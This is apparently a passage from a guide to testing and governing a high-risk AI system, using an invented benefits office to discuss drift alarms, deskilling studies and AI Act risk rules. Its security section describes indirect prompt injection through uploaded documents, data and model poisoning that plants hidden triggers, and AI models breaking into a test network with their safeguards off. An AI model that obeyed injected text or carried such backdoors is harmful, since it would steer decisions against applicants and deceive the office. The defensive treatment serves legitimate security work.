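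The next step is to estimate how often each condition occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows why this matters, using the example of a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs will measure 94% accuracy, and one who reverses the numbers will measure 86%. Both testers count correctly, but in Germany, where there are about three dogs for every four cats, the true accuracy would be 90.7%.

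Conditions also tend to occur together. Suppose a rush of applications, an unusually high share of phone photos and a long backlog each occur in 5% of weeks. If they were unrelated, all three would coincide in one week in 8,000, or about once in 150 years. But a factory closure could cause all three, since people who lose their jobs also lose access to the office scanner. They might then coincide almost every time there is a rush. Wiesbrock's method therefore has testers state how often each condition occurs and how it depends on the others, and software calculates the probability of each combination.

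These estimates come from past records or from judgement, and a new form has no past records. When a figure is a guess, the office should say so and check how much the result changes if the figure is off by half.

### Testing combinations and causing faults on purpose

Even four conditions with three settings each allow 81 combinations. The office might vary the form (old, new, or half of each), the documents (scans, photos, or some missing), the volume (normal, double, or five times normal) and the benefit rule (old, new, or in transition). Testers often try only enough combinations to cover every pair of settings, which takes nine here if they are chosen well. These tests can miss a fault that needs three particular settings at once, because nine combinations cover only 36 of the 108 possible triples.

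Wiesbrock objects that combinatorial tests don't account for how often each condition occurs, so they cannot give a valid failure rate for an AI system. They are still useful for finding faults. The office therefore needs two sets of test files: one that matches the real mix of conditions, to estimate the failure rate, and one with many difficult combinations.

Fault injection means breaking something on purpose to see what happens. On a copy of the system, testers could disconnect the pension register, delay its replies, return another person's record, or replace a page with a blank one. The worst result is that the system still produces an ordinary-looking recommendation to refuse. An error message is much better, as long as somebody reads it and the office can continue without the system.

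Testers often inject faults that are too simple, such as switching off a whole service, which everybody notices. Anthropic's first fault initially affected one request in 125, so the office should also corrupt one file in 125 and check whether its usual quality figures change. If they do not, those figures could not reveal such a fault in real use either. A test copy without the normal load or the fraud unit's software will also miss faults that depend on them. Deliberate attacks need separate tests.

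### Alarms for unfamiliar input

No list will include every condition, so the office also needs to know when incoming files stop resembling those it tested. It can track simple figures each week, such as the share of photos, the number of empty fields and the share of files marked "check". Similarly, Waymo now has an alarm that alerts staff to a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights.

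The office receives about 3,850 applications a week. If the system normally marks 10% of them "check", chance alone gives a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 3,850), or about 0.5 percentage points. An alarm set three standard deviations above normal, at about 11.5%, would give a false alarm about once in 14 years if only chance affected the figure. Real weeks vary more than that because of holidays and seasons, so the office should set the limit from several years of records. If the limit is too tight, staff will get used to false alarms and ignore real ones.

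An overall figure can also hide a complete failure for a small group. If 40 people a week use a special form for foster parents, and a change to the form makes the system mark all of them "check", the overall share marked "check" would rise only to about 10.9%, and no alarm would sound. Separate figures for each form would show the problem in the first week. No alarm based on the input would detect a new income limit, because the files would look the same as before, so the office has to keep track of changes in the law.

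### A new form and a wave of layoffs

Suppose the office plans to replace a form that asks for monthly income with one that asks for annual income. If the system reads 14,400 a year as 14,400 a month, it will recommend refusing people who are clearly eligible. Before the change, staff can enter the same 300 randomly chosen applicants on both forms and compare the recommendations. If all 300 pairs agree, the upper bound on the share of applicants for whom the form changes the result is 1%. That could still be 2,000 people a year, so the office may want to test 3,000 pairs.

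The test can miss malfunctions if staff fill in the new form more carefully than applicants would. Some applicants will keep writing their monthly income in the annual box. The office should have a few dozen members of the public complete the form and add their mistakes to the test files. For several months, the office will also receive both old and new forms, sometimes for the same household, so some test files should contain both.

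A wave of layoffs is harder to simulate because it affects the staff as well as the system. Suppose a large employer closes and applications double to 7,700 a week for four weeks. Many of the new applicants have just received severance pay, which looks like an unusually high monthly income, and the share marked "check" rises from 10% to 20%. Caseworkers can handle 500 such files a week and normally receive 385, but now they receive 1,540.

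The backlog grows by 1,040 files a week and reaches 4,160 by the end of the month. When the number of applications returns to normal, caseworkers can process only 115 extra files a week, so clearing the backlog takes about 36 weeks. This can happen even if the system never wrongly recommends a refusal.

The office can rehearse such a wave with archived files from an earlier closure, or with invented files that contain the right kind of payslips. The rehearsal should include caseworkers, because a load test of the software alone would show that it can process 7,700 files a week but would not reveal the queue. The office should also check archived files against current rules, since the treatment of severance pay may have changed.

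An alarm on the share marked "check" would go off in the first week, at 20%. If the company then corrected how the system treats severance pay, and the share fell back to 10%, the backlog after four weeks would be 1,850 files instead of 4,160. Clearing it would take about 16 weeks. The correction would also create a new version of the system, which the office would have to test during the rush before using it.

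## Managing security weaknesses that cannot all be removed

Attackers can search for the rare input that makes the benefits system fail and then reuse it, whereas a new form or a wave of layoffs reaches the system by chance. If one document in a million could trick the system into recommending "grant", the office's 3,000 test files would almost certainly not include such a document, but an attacker would need to find only one.

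Even a defence that nearly always works can fail against a persistent attacker. Suppose a filter catches 99% of documents that contain hidden instructions. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 such documents has a 63% chance of getting at least one past the filter (1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63), and 300 attempts raise the chance to 95%. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) therefore rejects the argument that a 99% fix is good enough. The standard fix for a similar attack on databases works every time if programmers apply it correctly. Willison argues that if that fix worked only 99% of the time, nothing people do online with those databases would be safe.

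The filter is more useful if the office also limits the number of attempts per account. An attacker with one account limited to five uploads has about a 5% chance of success. But with 60 stolen or fake accounts, the attacker can again make 300 attempts.

### Attacks specific to AI

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, defines the main attacks on AI systems. In direct prompt injection, attackers type instructions into the system, while in indirect prompt injection they put the instructions in a document or web page that the system reads later. The benefits office mainly has to worry about the indirect form, because any applicant can upload documents.

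Data poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from or looks up while working. If the company retrains the benefits system every year on the office's past decisions, someone who can alter those records can influence future recommendations. Model poisoning means tampering with the model itself, its training process or a ready-made component. An attacker can use it to plant hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain signal. The office's 3,000 test files would not reveal such behaviour unless one of them happened to contain the signal. The office can ask the company where its data and components came from and who was able to change them, but it can rarely check the answers.

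Attackers can steal a model by copying its files, or by sending it many inputs and using the outputs to build an imitation. For the office, the main danger is that attackers can then practise on their copy without leaving a trace in the office's logs. Other attacks extract information about the training data, so a model trained on old benefit files might reveal details about the people in them.

### Why prompt injection may never be fully preventable

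In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out its position in David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which compares prompt injection with SQL injection, the database attack that Willison mentions. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into an ordinary field, such as surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so the database never treats a surname as a command.

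Language models do not separate instructions from data. A model receives its instructions and any document it is given as one run of text, and repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). If a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, nothing in the model's design marks that sentence as data. David C concludes that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully preventable.

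Developers can make an attack less likely to succeed by training a model to give priority to its own instructions, marking which text is data, or scanning documents for suspected attacks. But David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways, and against products whose sellers claim to "stop" prompt injection. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

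Other researchers are more optimistic about what careful design can achieve. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) cites six design patterns for AI agents with "provable resistance to prompt injections". David C recommends the same line of research, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. These designs limit what hostile text can make the rest of the system do, but the text may still fool the model.

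One simple rule of this kind is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, notes that the rule would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", as the rule's author acknowledged. This would be a serious limitation for an assistant that is supposed to read a manager's email and act on it, but a minor one for the benefits system, which only has to read files and recommend one of three outcomes. Khoo and colleagues expect significant residual risk in AI agents even after an organisation has put several controls in place.

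### How attack and defence changed in 2026

The benefits system also includes a website, servers and a database, which attackers may find easier to break into than the model. AI became much better at such attacks in 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help. In April, a model had completed an earlier network from the institute for the first time, but that network had weak defences and a route that the testers had planted. Zero Energy had stronger defences and no planted route.

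GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). By the reasoning behind the rule of three, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network could still be as low as 78%.

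For this test, AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions of the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching, and that the network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, similar to the access of an attacker who had already got inside. The result therefore does not show that a member of the public could break into the benefits office with a released model. But it gives the office good reason to assume that an attacker who controls one staff computer can reach the others.

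Other models are catching up on the easier network. NIST found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed it in one of ten attempts. Four other publicly released models had already completed it, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts.

AI also helped researchers exploit two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the flaws were more than ten years old. Researchers had noticed bugs in 2024 but found no way to exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026, a team at the security firm Calif used AI to develop working attacks.

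PHP's maintainers had also struggled to agree on a fix. Some solutions risked breaking existing software, and work on one of the flaws stopped and restarted for months, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). Fixes for both flaws came out on 21 October.

OpenAI said that AI had found the PHP flaws before attackers did, according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026). But InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the fixes came out. Both statements can be true, since the attackers may have learned of the flaws from the work on fixing them. Whittaker concludes that website owners largely averted a wave of mass break-ins.

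A rise in AI-assisted attacks took longer to become visible. In early November, officials had seen no increase in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). So far, then, these attacks are a greater threat to an office that is slow to fix known flaws than to one that is up to date but may have unknown flaws.

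Defenders use the same models. AISI staff spent two weeks using AI to search a test copy of their research platform for setup errors. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. But Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026). The benefits office, for example, could hardly let an AI agent reconfigure its payment server without first testing the changes, whereas an attacker loses little if an agent breaks something.

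Mathematical proof may help defenders more than a faster search for flaws, because one proof can rule out a whole class of them. A computer can check every step, so nobody has to trust the person or the AI that wrote the proof. But a proof can take years to write. Experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

Each proof also covers only the property it states. For example, it might show that the software for opening uploaded images cannot crash with a memory error, but only for files up to a set size. Nobody has defined "not fooled by a document" precisely enough to prove it about a language model, so proofs can protect the software around the benefits model better than the model itself.

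### Whether finding flaws leaves fewer of them

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), the computer security researcher Eric Rescorla questioned whether searching for flaws makes software safer. He looked at records of flaws in several programs and found no clear sign that people discovered fewer as the programs aged. If a program has so many flaws that fixing a few hardly reduces the total, attackers are unlikely to find those same few independently. Publishing a flaw along with its fix may then do more harm than good, because attackers can use the published details to break into computers that don't yet have the fix.

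The argument depends on how many flaws remain. Suppose a program has 1,000 equally hard-to-find flaws and its makers fix 50. An attacker who picks one of the original 1,000 at random has a 95% chance of picking one that still works. If the program had started with only 60 flaws, the same 50 fixes would reduce that chance to 17%.

Evidence from 2026 gives little sign that the supply of flaws is running out. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, according to the head of the NCSC. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. The PHP case also shows that the number of usable flaws can grow even when the program stays the same, because better tools can make an apparently harmless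 bug exploitable.

But the same evidence weakens Rescorla's case against searching. If attackers and defenders examine the same code with the same models, they are more likely to find the same flaws, so each fix is more likely to stop a real attack. Nobody has yet measured how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws with current models, so the strength of this argument for searching is a matter of judgement.

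The benefits office could estimate how many flaws its system has by hiring two teams to independently attack a copy of it. If one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and five are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. The teams have found 30 between them, so about 30 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

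### Protecting the office from uploaded files

The office should assume that some attacks will succeed and work out what someone who fully controlled the model could do. One hidden instruction could expose a year's 200,000 applications if the model can search all the office's files, but only one application if the model can open just the file it is working on. The model should therefore have no access to other files, email or the payment system. Ordinary software should enforce these limits, because an attacker could get the model to ignore a rule in its written instructions.

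The office can also keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that makes recommendations. One model reads each upload and fills in fixed fields, such as the income, the period and the name of the payer. An ordinary program then rejects any entry that is not a valid amount, a date or a name on an approved list. The part that makes recommendations receives only the completed fields, so a sentence hidden in an upload never reaches it.

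An applicant could still trick the reading model into entering a false income. This would gain the applicant no more than forging a pension statement would, and the office can catch both by comparing the figure with the pension register. No register can confirm a landlord's letter, so a caseworker should compare the fields the model filled in with an image of the page.

The applicant may also be the victim of an attack. An employer or former partner who supplies a letter could hide text in it that leads the system to recommend refusal, and the applicant might never learn why. Anyone who appeals should therefore be able to have a caseworker decide again from the original documents, without seeing the recommendation.

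To find tricks that produce wrongful grants, staff could recheck a random 5% of grants in the same way. Someone who uses a trick once has a 95% chance of escaping the check. But if 100 applicants use the same trick, the chance that all of them escape is only 0.6% (0.95^100).

The office also needs deadlines for fixing known flaws. If it updated its servers once a month, a new fix would wait about 15 days on average. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC now wants organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours. The office could set a deadline of 24 hours for serious flaws in the upload page and two weeks for minor ones in systems that outsiders cannot reach. Staff should rerun their standard set of test files after each fix, as after any other change.

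A deadline for installing a fix does not help before the fix exists, and attackers tried to exploit the PHP flaws at least four days before the fixes came out. The office should therefore be able to close the upload page for a week and accept paper instead, without penalising anyone whose documents arrive late.

Finally, the office can pay outsiders who report flaws. It should give them a copy of the system with invented applicants and promise not to sue anyone who follows the rules. The rules should count a document that changes a recommendation as a flaw, even if the software works as designed. One person needs the authority to decide on a fix, or a report may go unresolved, as happened with PHP.

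### Article 15 and the draft standard

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

- tampering with training data
- tampering with ready-made components used in training
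- inputs designed to make the model fail
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

The word "appropriate" is vague, and prEN 18282 is meant to give providers objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate. Under the draft, the provider identifies the system's weaknesses and the threats to it, chooses measures against each kind of attack, tests them and documents the results. The draft also covers what testers should assume about an attacker's knowledge. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation.

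The standards bodies sent the draft out for comment in May 2026, and it may still change. The draft leaves ordinary cybersecurity to other standards, so the company could follow every part of it and still run the upload page on a version of PHP with a known flaw. The benefits office should therefore ask the company both how it protects the model and which standard it applies to the servers and the website.

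According to CEN-CENELEC, cybersecurity risks cannot all be eliminated, and the draft does not guarantee protection against every attack. The company should not cite compliance as grounds for calling its system "secure" without qualification.

### Wording a security claim

"The system is protected against prompt injection" gives the office nothing to check. A useful claim names the version, the attackers, the time they had and what they achieved. For example, the company could write:

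> In March, two specialists who knew the system's design spent ten days trying to change recommendations in version 3.2 through uploaded documents. They succeeded with 4 of 150 documents. None of the 150 caused the model to open another applicant's file. We have since blocked the four documents but have not repeated the test. The specialists did not test for tampered training data or attack the office's network.

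The office should not treat 4 in 150 as the share of attacks that will succeed, because that share depends on how skilled the attackers are and how often they try. The sentence about other applicants' files is more useful for estimating the possible damage, though it too covers only what these two people tried in ten days. Nobody has repeated the test, and blocking four documents does not block reworded versions of them, so the office should ask for a new test.

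A security claim should also specify which tools the attackers used and expire when much stronger tools appear. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every time it attacked AISI's network. If AISI had tested only that model, it could truthfully have reported that the network withstood every attack. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the same network in all 12 runs.

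## Tracking slow effects on society

Some harms take years to build up, whereas an attack on the benefits office can do its damage in a day. The slow harms don't require an attacker. They arise when many systems, each working as intended, together change how people work, learn or treat one another.

### How harm builds up while every system works

Suppose five employers each use software that wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants. If the five programs make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all five reject a given suitable applicant is one in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If all five employers use the same program, and it gives the applicant the same result each time, the chance is one in ten. Each employer's error rate is 10% in both cases, so five separate assessments could not distinguish the two situations.

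Small changes can also add up. If the benefits system saves so much time that the office takes on two fewer trainees a year, its assessment is unlikely to list this as a harm. But if 100 offices do the same, 200 fewer people learn the work each year, and in ten years every office may struggle to hire experienced caseworkers.

The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment would not reveal either problem, because it covers the deployer's own process and the people affected by that process. Even a wider study would be difficult. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) note in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* that the effects of AI vary widely across society and are hard to separate from those of other technologies and social changes.

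### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that such effects are hard to prevent. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee what it will do to society. By the time they can see the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Before launch, the benefits office can cancel its contract at little cost, but it does not know whether caseworkers will forget how to decide cases without the system. If 15% of them leave each year, only 44% of today's staff will remain after five years (0.85⁵ = 0.44), and their replacements will never have worked without recommendations. By then the office may know about the harm but have too few people who can decide cases without the system.

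*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) argues that the dilemma rests on questionable assumptions about time, knowledge and power. There are historical counterexamples to both of the dilemma's claims, that a technology's harms are hard to foresee early and that the technology is hard to change once it is widely used. Scientists publicly warned in 1925 that lead in petrol would poison people, yet some countries sold leaded petrol for cars until 2021. In 1987, governments agreed to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although refrigerators and spray cans around the world depended on them. This late change was possible partly because industry could develop substitutes.

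Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless either, and advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. For the benefits office, this could mean signing a two-year contract instead of a ten-year one and making sure some caseworkers keep their skills. The office would still need a way to notice problems early.

### Preparing for rare, society-wide harms

Some harms may come too suddenly for gradual correction. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2024) argues that regulators should prepare for them. "Black swan" is Nassim Taleb's term for an event that is unexpected, has extreme effects and seems easy to explain afterwards. Kolt expects AI to cause such events because its abilities often appear suddenly as models grow, and new harms can appear just as suddenly.

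Kolt sees an early sign of AI's effects on society in Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, which banned answers written by ChatGPT. The answers looked reliable but were often wrong, and there were too many for the site to check individually. On a larger scale, AI systems that talk to millions of people could subtly shift those people's values or influence elections.

Market forces are unlikely to prevent this, according to Kolt, because AI companies do not bear the cost of harm that is spread across society. Suppose a safeguard would cost a company €1 million and save 50 million people €1 each. Society would gain a net €49 million, but the company would lose €1 million, and nobody would sue over €1. Kolt also criticised the proposed AI Act for concentrating on immediate risks. The final law added a requirement for providers of the most capable general-purpose models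 to assess and reduce "systemic risks".

Kolt proposes five principles for regulation: anticipation, diversification, scalability, experimentation and recalibrating risk.

One objection is that such harms are too speculative to regulate. Legislators cannot write a rule against a truly unforeseeable event, and if an event is merely unlikely, they need a rough idea of its probability. Preventing a €10 billion loss is worth up to €10 million a year if its annual probability is one in 1,000, but only €10,000 if it is one in a million, and for a new kind of harm nobody can say which is closer. Even afterwards, people may disagree about what was unforeseeable. Kolt gives Covid-19 as an example of a black swan, but Taleb opposed calling it one.

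The objection is strong against costly rules aimed at one imagined disaster, but weaker against cheap preparations that would help in many situations. For example, if caseworkers can still decide files unaided, the office can keep working after a cyberattack, a supplier's bankruptcy or a failure nobody has thought of. Some decision rules also do not need a probability.

### Young workers' jobs

Employment is one of the few slow effects for which researchers have detailed figures from before and after the spread of generative AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how far language models could take over their tasks.

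From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations ended up with 19% fewer young workers than if they had grown at the same rate as the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. The gap among young workers came from reduced hiring, not from more of them losing or leaving their jobs.

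Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their study does not show that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the difference between the most and least exposed groups shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. It is unclear which figure is better, because something else, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates, or AI may be replacing the knowledge that universities teach.

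The most exposed occupations had also done unusually well early in the pandemic. Compared with the least exposed, they rose about 13 points and later fell about 30, so a return to normal cannot explain roughly 17 points of the fall.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider it a mistake to blame AI for the decline in young workers' employment. A rival explanation is the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022, but adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changed the result. An effect of AI would better explain why young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves.

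The size of the gap is also uncertain. The payroll sample includes too many large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 in a national survey, which is small enough to be due to chance. Comparing occupations may also exaggerate the effect, because a graduate who becomes a nurse's aide when software firms are not hiring lowers employment in exposed jobs and raises it in the others.

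French figures show a similar pattern in hiring. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, uses administrative records of permanent contracts and a survey of firms' AI use. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. But departures also fell, by 23% and 6% respectively. A highly exposed occupation that started with 100 hires and 100 departures a year would now have 72 hires and 77 departures, a net loss of only five jobs. Total employment at firms that use AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

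Evidence from Canada is mixed. The Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. The study could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. A later study by the agency found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*).

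The Bank of Canada, however, found that workers in occupations highly exposed to AI had more trouble finding jobs than those in the least exposed. According to The Logic, the gap in job-finding rates grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025, but there was almost no difference in how often people lost or left jobs. The bank's researchers cautioned that this does not show that AI alone was responsible.

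None of these designs can establish causation, because AI was not randomly assigned to employers or workers. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not has a similar weakness, since a firm may adopt AI because its business was already changing. The results are still useful as warnings, and they suggest tracking how many young people a profession hires, because total employment can look healthy for years after that hiring has fallen.

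### Endoscopists' detection rates

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish clinics. These doctors examine the bowel with a camera to look for growths that could turn into cancer. In late 2021, the clinics introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, but used it only on some days, so the researchers could see how the same doctors performed without it.

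In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they did so in 145 of 648 examinations without AI, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The study still cannot show that AI caused the fall. The clinics randomly assigned patients to examinations with or without AI, but every doctor got the AI, so the main result compares examinations before and after its introduction, with no group of doctors who did not get it. Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer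 growths, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but this adjustment could not account for everything that changed.

If AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused without it. That seems more plausible than the doctors forgetting their skills within three months, since each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Practice may restore a lost skill, but a doctor who has stopped paying attention may need a different remedy. It is unclear how much the fall harmed patients, because the average number of advanced growths found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

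A stronger study would randomly choose which clinics get the AI first, then compare how doctors in both groups perform without it. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised trials.

### AI companions and loneliness

Some people talk to chatbots as they would to a friend, which may slowly change how much time they spend with other people. Suppose a survey of young people finds that 30% have used an AI companion, that these users report more loneliness than the rest, and that 90% of all respondents have at least one close friend they meet in person.

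Even if everyone in the other 10% had used an AI companion, 20 of the 30 percentage points would come from people who also had a close friend. So at least two-thirds of users would not have replaced all their close friends with AI, though they might see those friends less often.

A one-time survey cannot show whether AI companions make people lonely. Lonely people may turn to AI for company, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may lead to both loneliness and AI use. Asking the same people again a year later would help show which came first. To test whether the companions cause loneliness, researchers could ask a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers to stop using theirs for a month and compare the two halves. This would reveal only short-term effects on people willing to take part, not the effects of growing up with an AI companion.

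### Setting an indicator and a trigger before launch

A benefits office with, say, 80 caseworkers can plan a better study of its own staff than most researchers manage after an AI system has launched, though it cannot determine how AI affects the whole profession. The study has to start before launch, while the office can still record how caseworkers perform without the system and choose who gets it first.

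| Step | What the benefits office does |
|---|---|
| Name the effect it fears | Caseworkers lose the ability to decide a file without a recommendation |
| Choose an early indicator | The share of old files with a known right outcome that they decide correctly unaided |
| Record a baseline | Every caseworker decides 20 such files before launch |
| Keep a comparison group | A lottery picks 40 caseworkers who work without the system for the first year |
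| Fix the value that triggers a review | A fall at least four percentage points larger than in the comparison group |

An early indicator should change before the harm becomes serious. Successful appeals would be a poor indicator, because good recommendations from the system can hide a caseworker's loss of skill. How often caseworkers overrule the system is easy to record and should be part of its regular monitoring, but a fall could mean either that they have stopped reading the files or that the recommendations have improved.

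The office already has 3,000 old files with settled outcomes. If one caseworker from each group decides each file, a round uses 800 files, so three rounds in the first year use 2,400. At the usual pace of about 11 files a day, each caseworker needs about two days per round. The office should leave out any file whose right outcome has changed because the benefit rules changed.

Suppose both groups decide 92% of the files correctly before launch. A year later, the caseworkers who use the system score 86% unaided and the others score 91%. The comparison group's one-point fall may be due to harder files, so the office should subtract it from the other group's six-point fall. The remaining five points exceed the trigger. If all 80 caseworkers later lost as much skill and the system then failed for a week, they would make about 190 more wrong decisions on that week's 3,850 files.

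The office can calculate how often chance alone would set off the trigger. With 800 decisions, the standard error of one group's score is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 800), or about one percentage point. The comparison uses four such scores, two from each group, which doubles the standard error to about 1.9 points. A gap of four points or more would appear by chance in about one comparison in 50. The office would detect a real loss of six points about five times in six, but a real loss of two points only about one time in seven. A lower trigger would catch more small losses but cause more false alarms.

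The office should decide what will trigger a review before it sees any results, as with its measure of fairness, and name the person who will lead the review. After the review, the office might try one day a week without recommendations, then test again to see whether scores recover. Nobody knows yet whether that would work. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the colonoscopy study, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to the loss of skills.

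### How tracking can fail

Without a baseline, a harmful change can look like a benefit. After the Polish clinics introduced AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 25.3% of examinations with it and 22.4% without it. A clinic that started counting only then would have concluded that AI helped. But the rate before AI was introduced was 28.4%, so the doctors may have done better then. An office that has already launched its system can't record a true baseline, but it can test new recruits before they first use the system, or ask staff at an office that has not yet adopted one to take the same test.

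The comparison group may also disappear. Some of the 40 caseworkers without the system might paste difficult files into a chatbot on their phones, which would make the two groups more alike and hide a loss of skill. The office should ask about this anonymously in each round. After the first year, when everyone has the system, only the original baseline remains for comparison, and changes in the rules and staff will gradually make it less useful. Extending the lottery for a second year would delay this, but the office would lose any time the system would have saved the caseworkers still without it.

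The hardest failure to fix is that nobody may be responsible for an effect that many systems produce together. If 100 offices each hire two fewer trainees, each can reasonably say that its own decision was harmless, and the company that sold them the software employs no caseworkers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues maintain public indicators of AI's effects on employment, but a research group cannot order employers to train more people.

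The ministry that funds benefits offices could take on this task. Each year, it could collect the same two figures from every office: the number of trainees hired and the share of files that caseworkers decide correctly unaided. It could also name an official who must act if the national total falls below a set level. The ministry could then pay for 200 trainee places, which no single office has reason to do.

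## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

After assessing and testing its system, the benefits office still cannot call it harmless. The test found no errors, but it does not rule out up to 200 wrongful refusals a year. A hidden instruction might still change a recommendation, and nobody knows whether caseworkers will lose their skills. Somebody has to decide whether to launch the system despite these risks. More testing can inform that decision but cannot settle it, because it also depends on how much harm is worth accepting and who would suffer it.

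### What the law leaves open

Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". It does not define "acceptable" or specify who decides, but the duty falls on the provider, so in the invented case the software company decides.

The text published by the European Commission requires the company to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, so it cannot rely on a warning in the manual where it could have built in a safeguard. The company must control the risks it cannot remove, and give the office the information it needs and, where appropriate, training. It must also test the system against thresholds it set beforehand, which prevents it from choosing a limit to match its results.

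The separate judgement on the whole system matters because small risks add up. If the company lists ten hazards and accepts up to 50 wrongful refusals a year from each, a system that causes 40 from each passes all ten checks but wrongly refuses 400 people a year.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two companies could therefore set very different limits for similar systems. The draft has separate clauses on criteria for single risks and for the overall risk, and an annex on criteria for interference with fundamental rights. The German consultation on the draft closed on 11 November 2026, and the text may still change.

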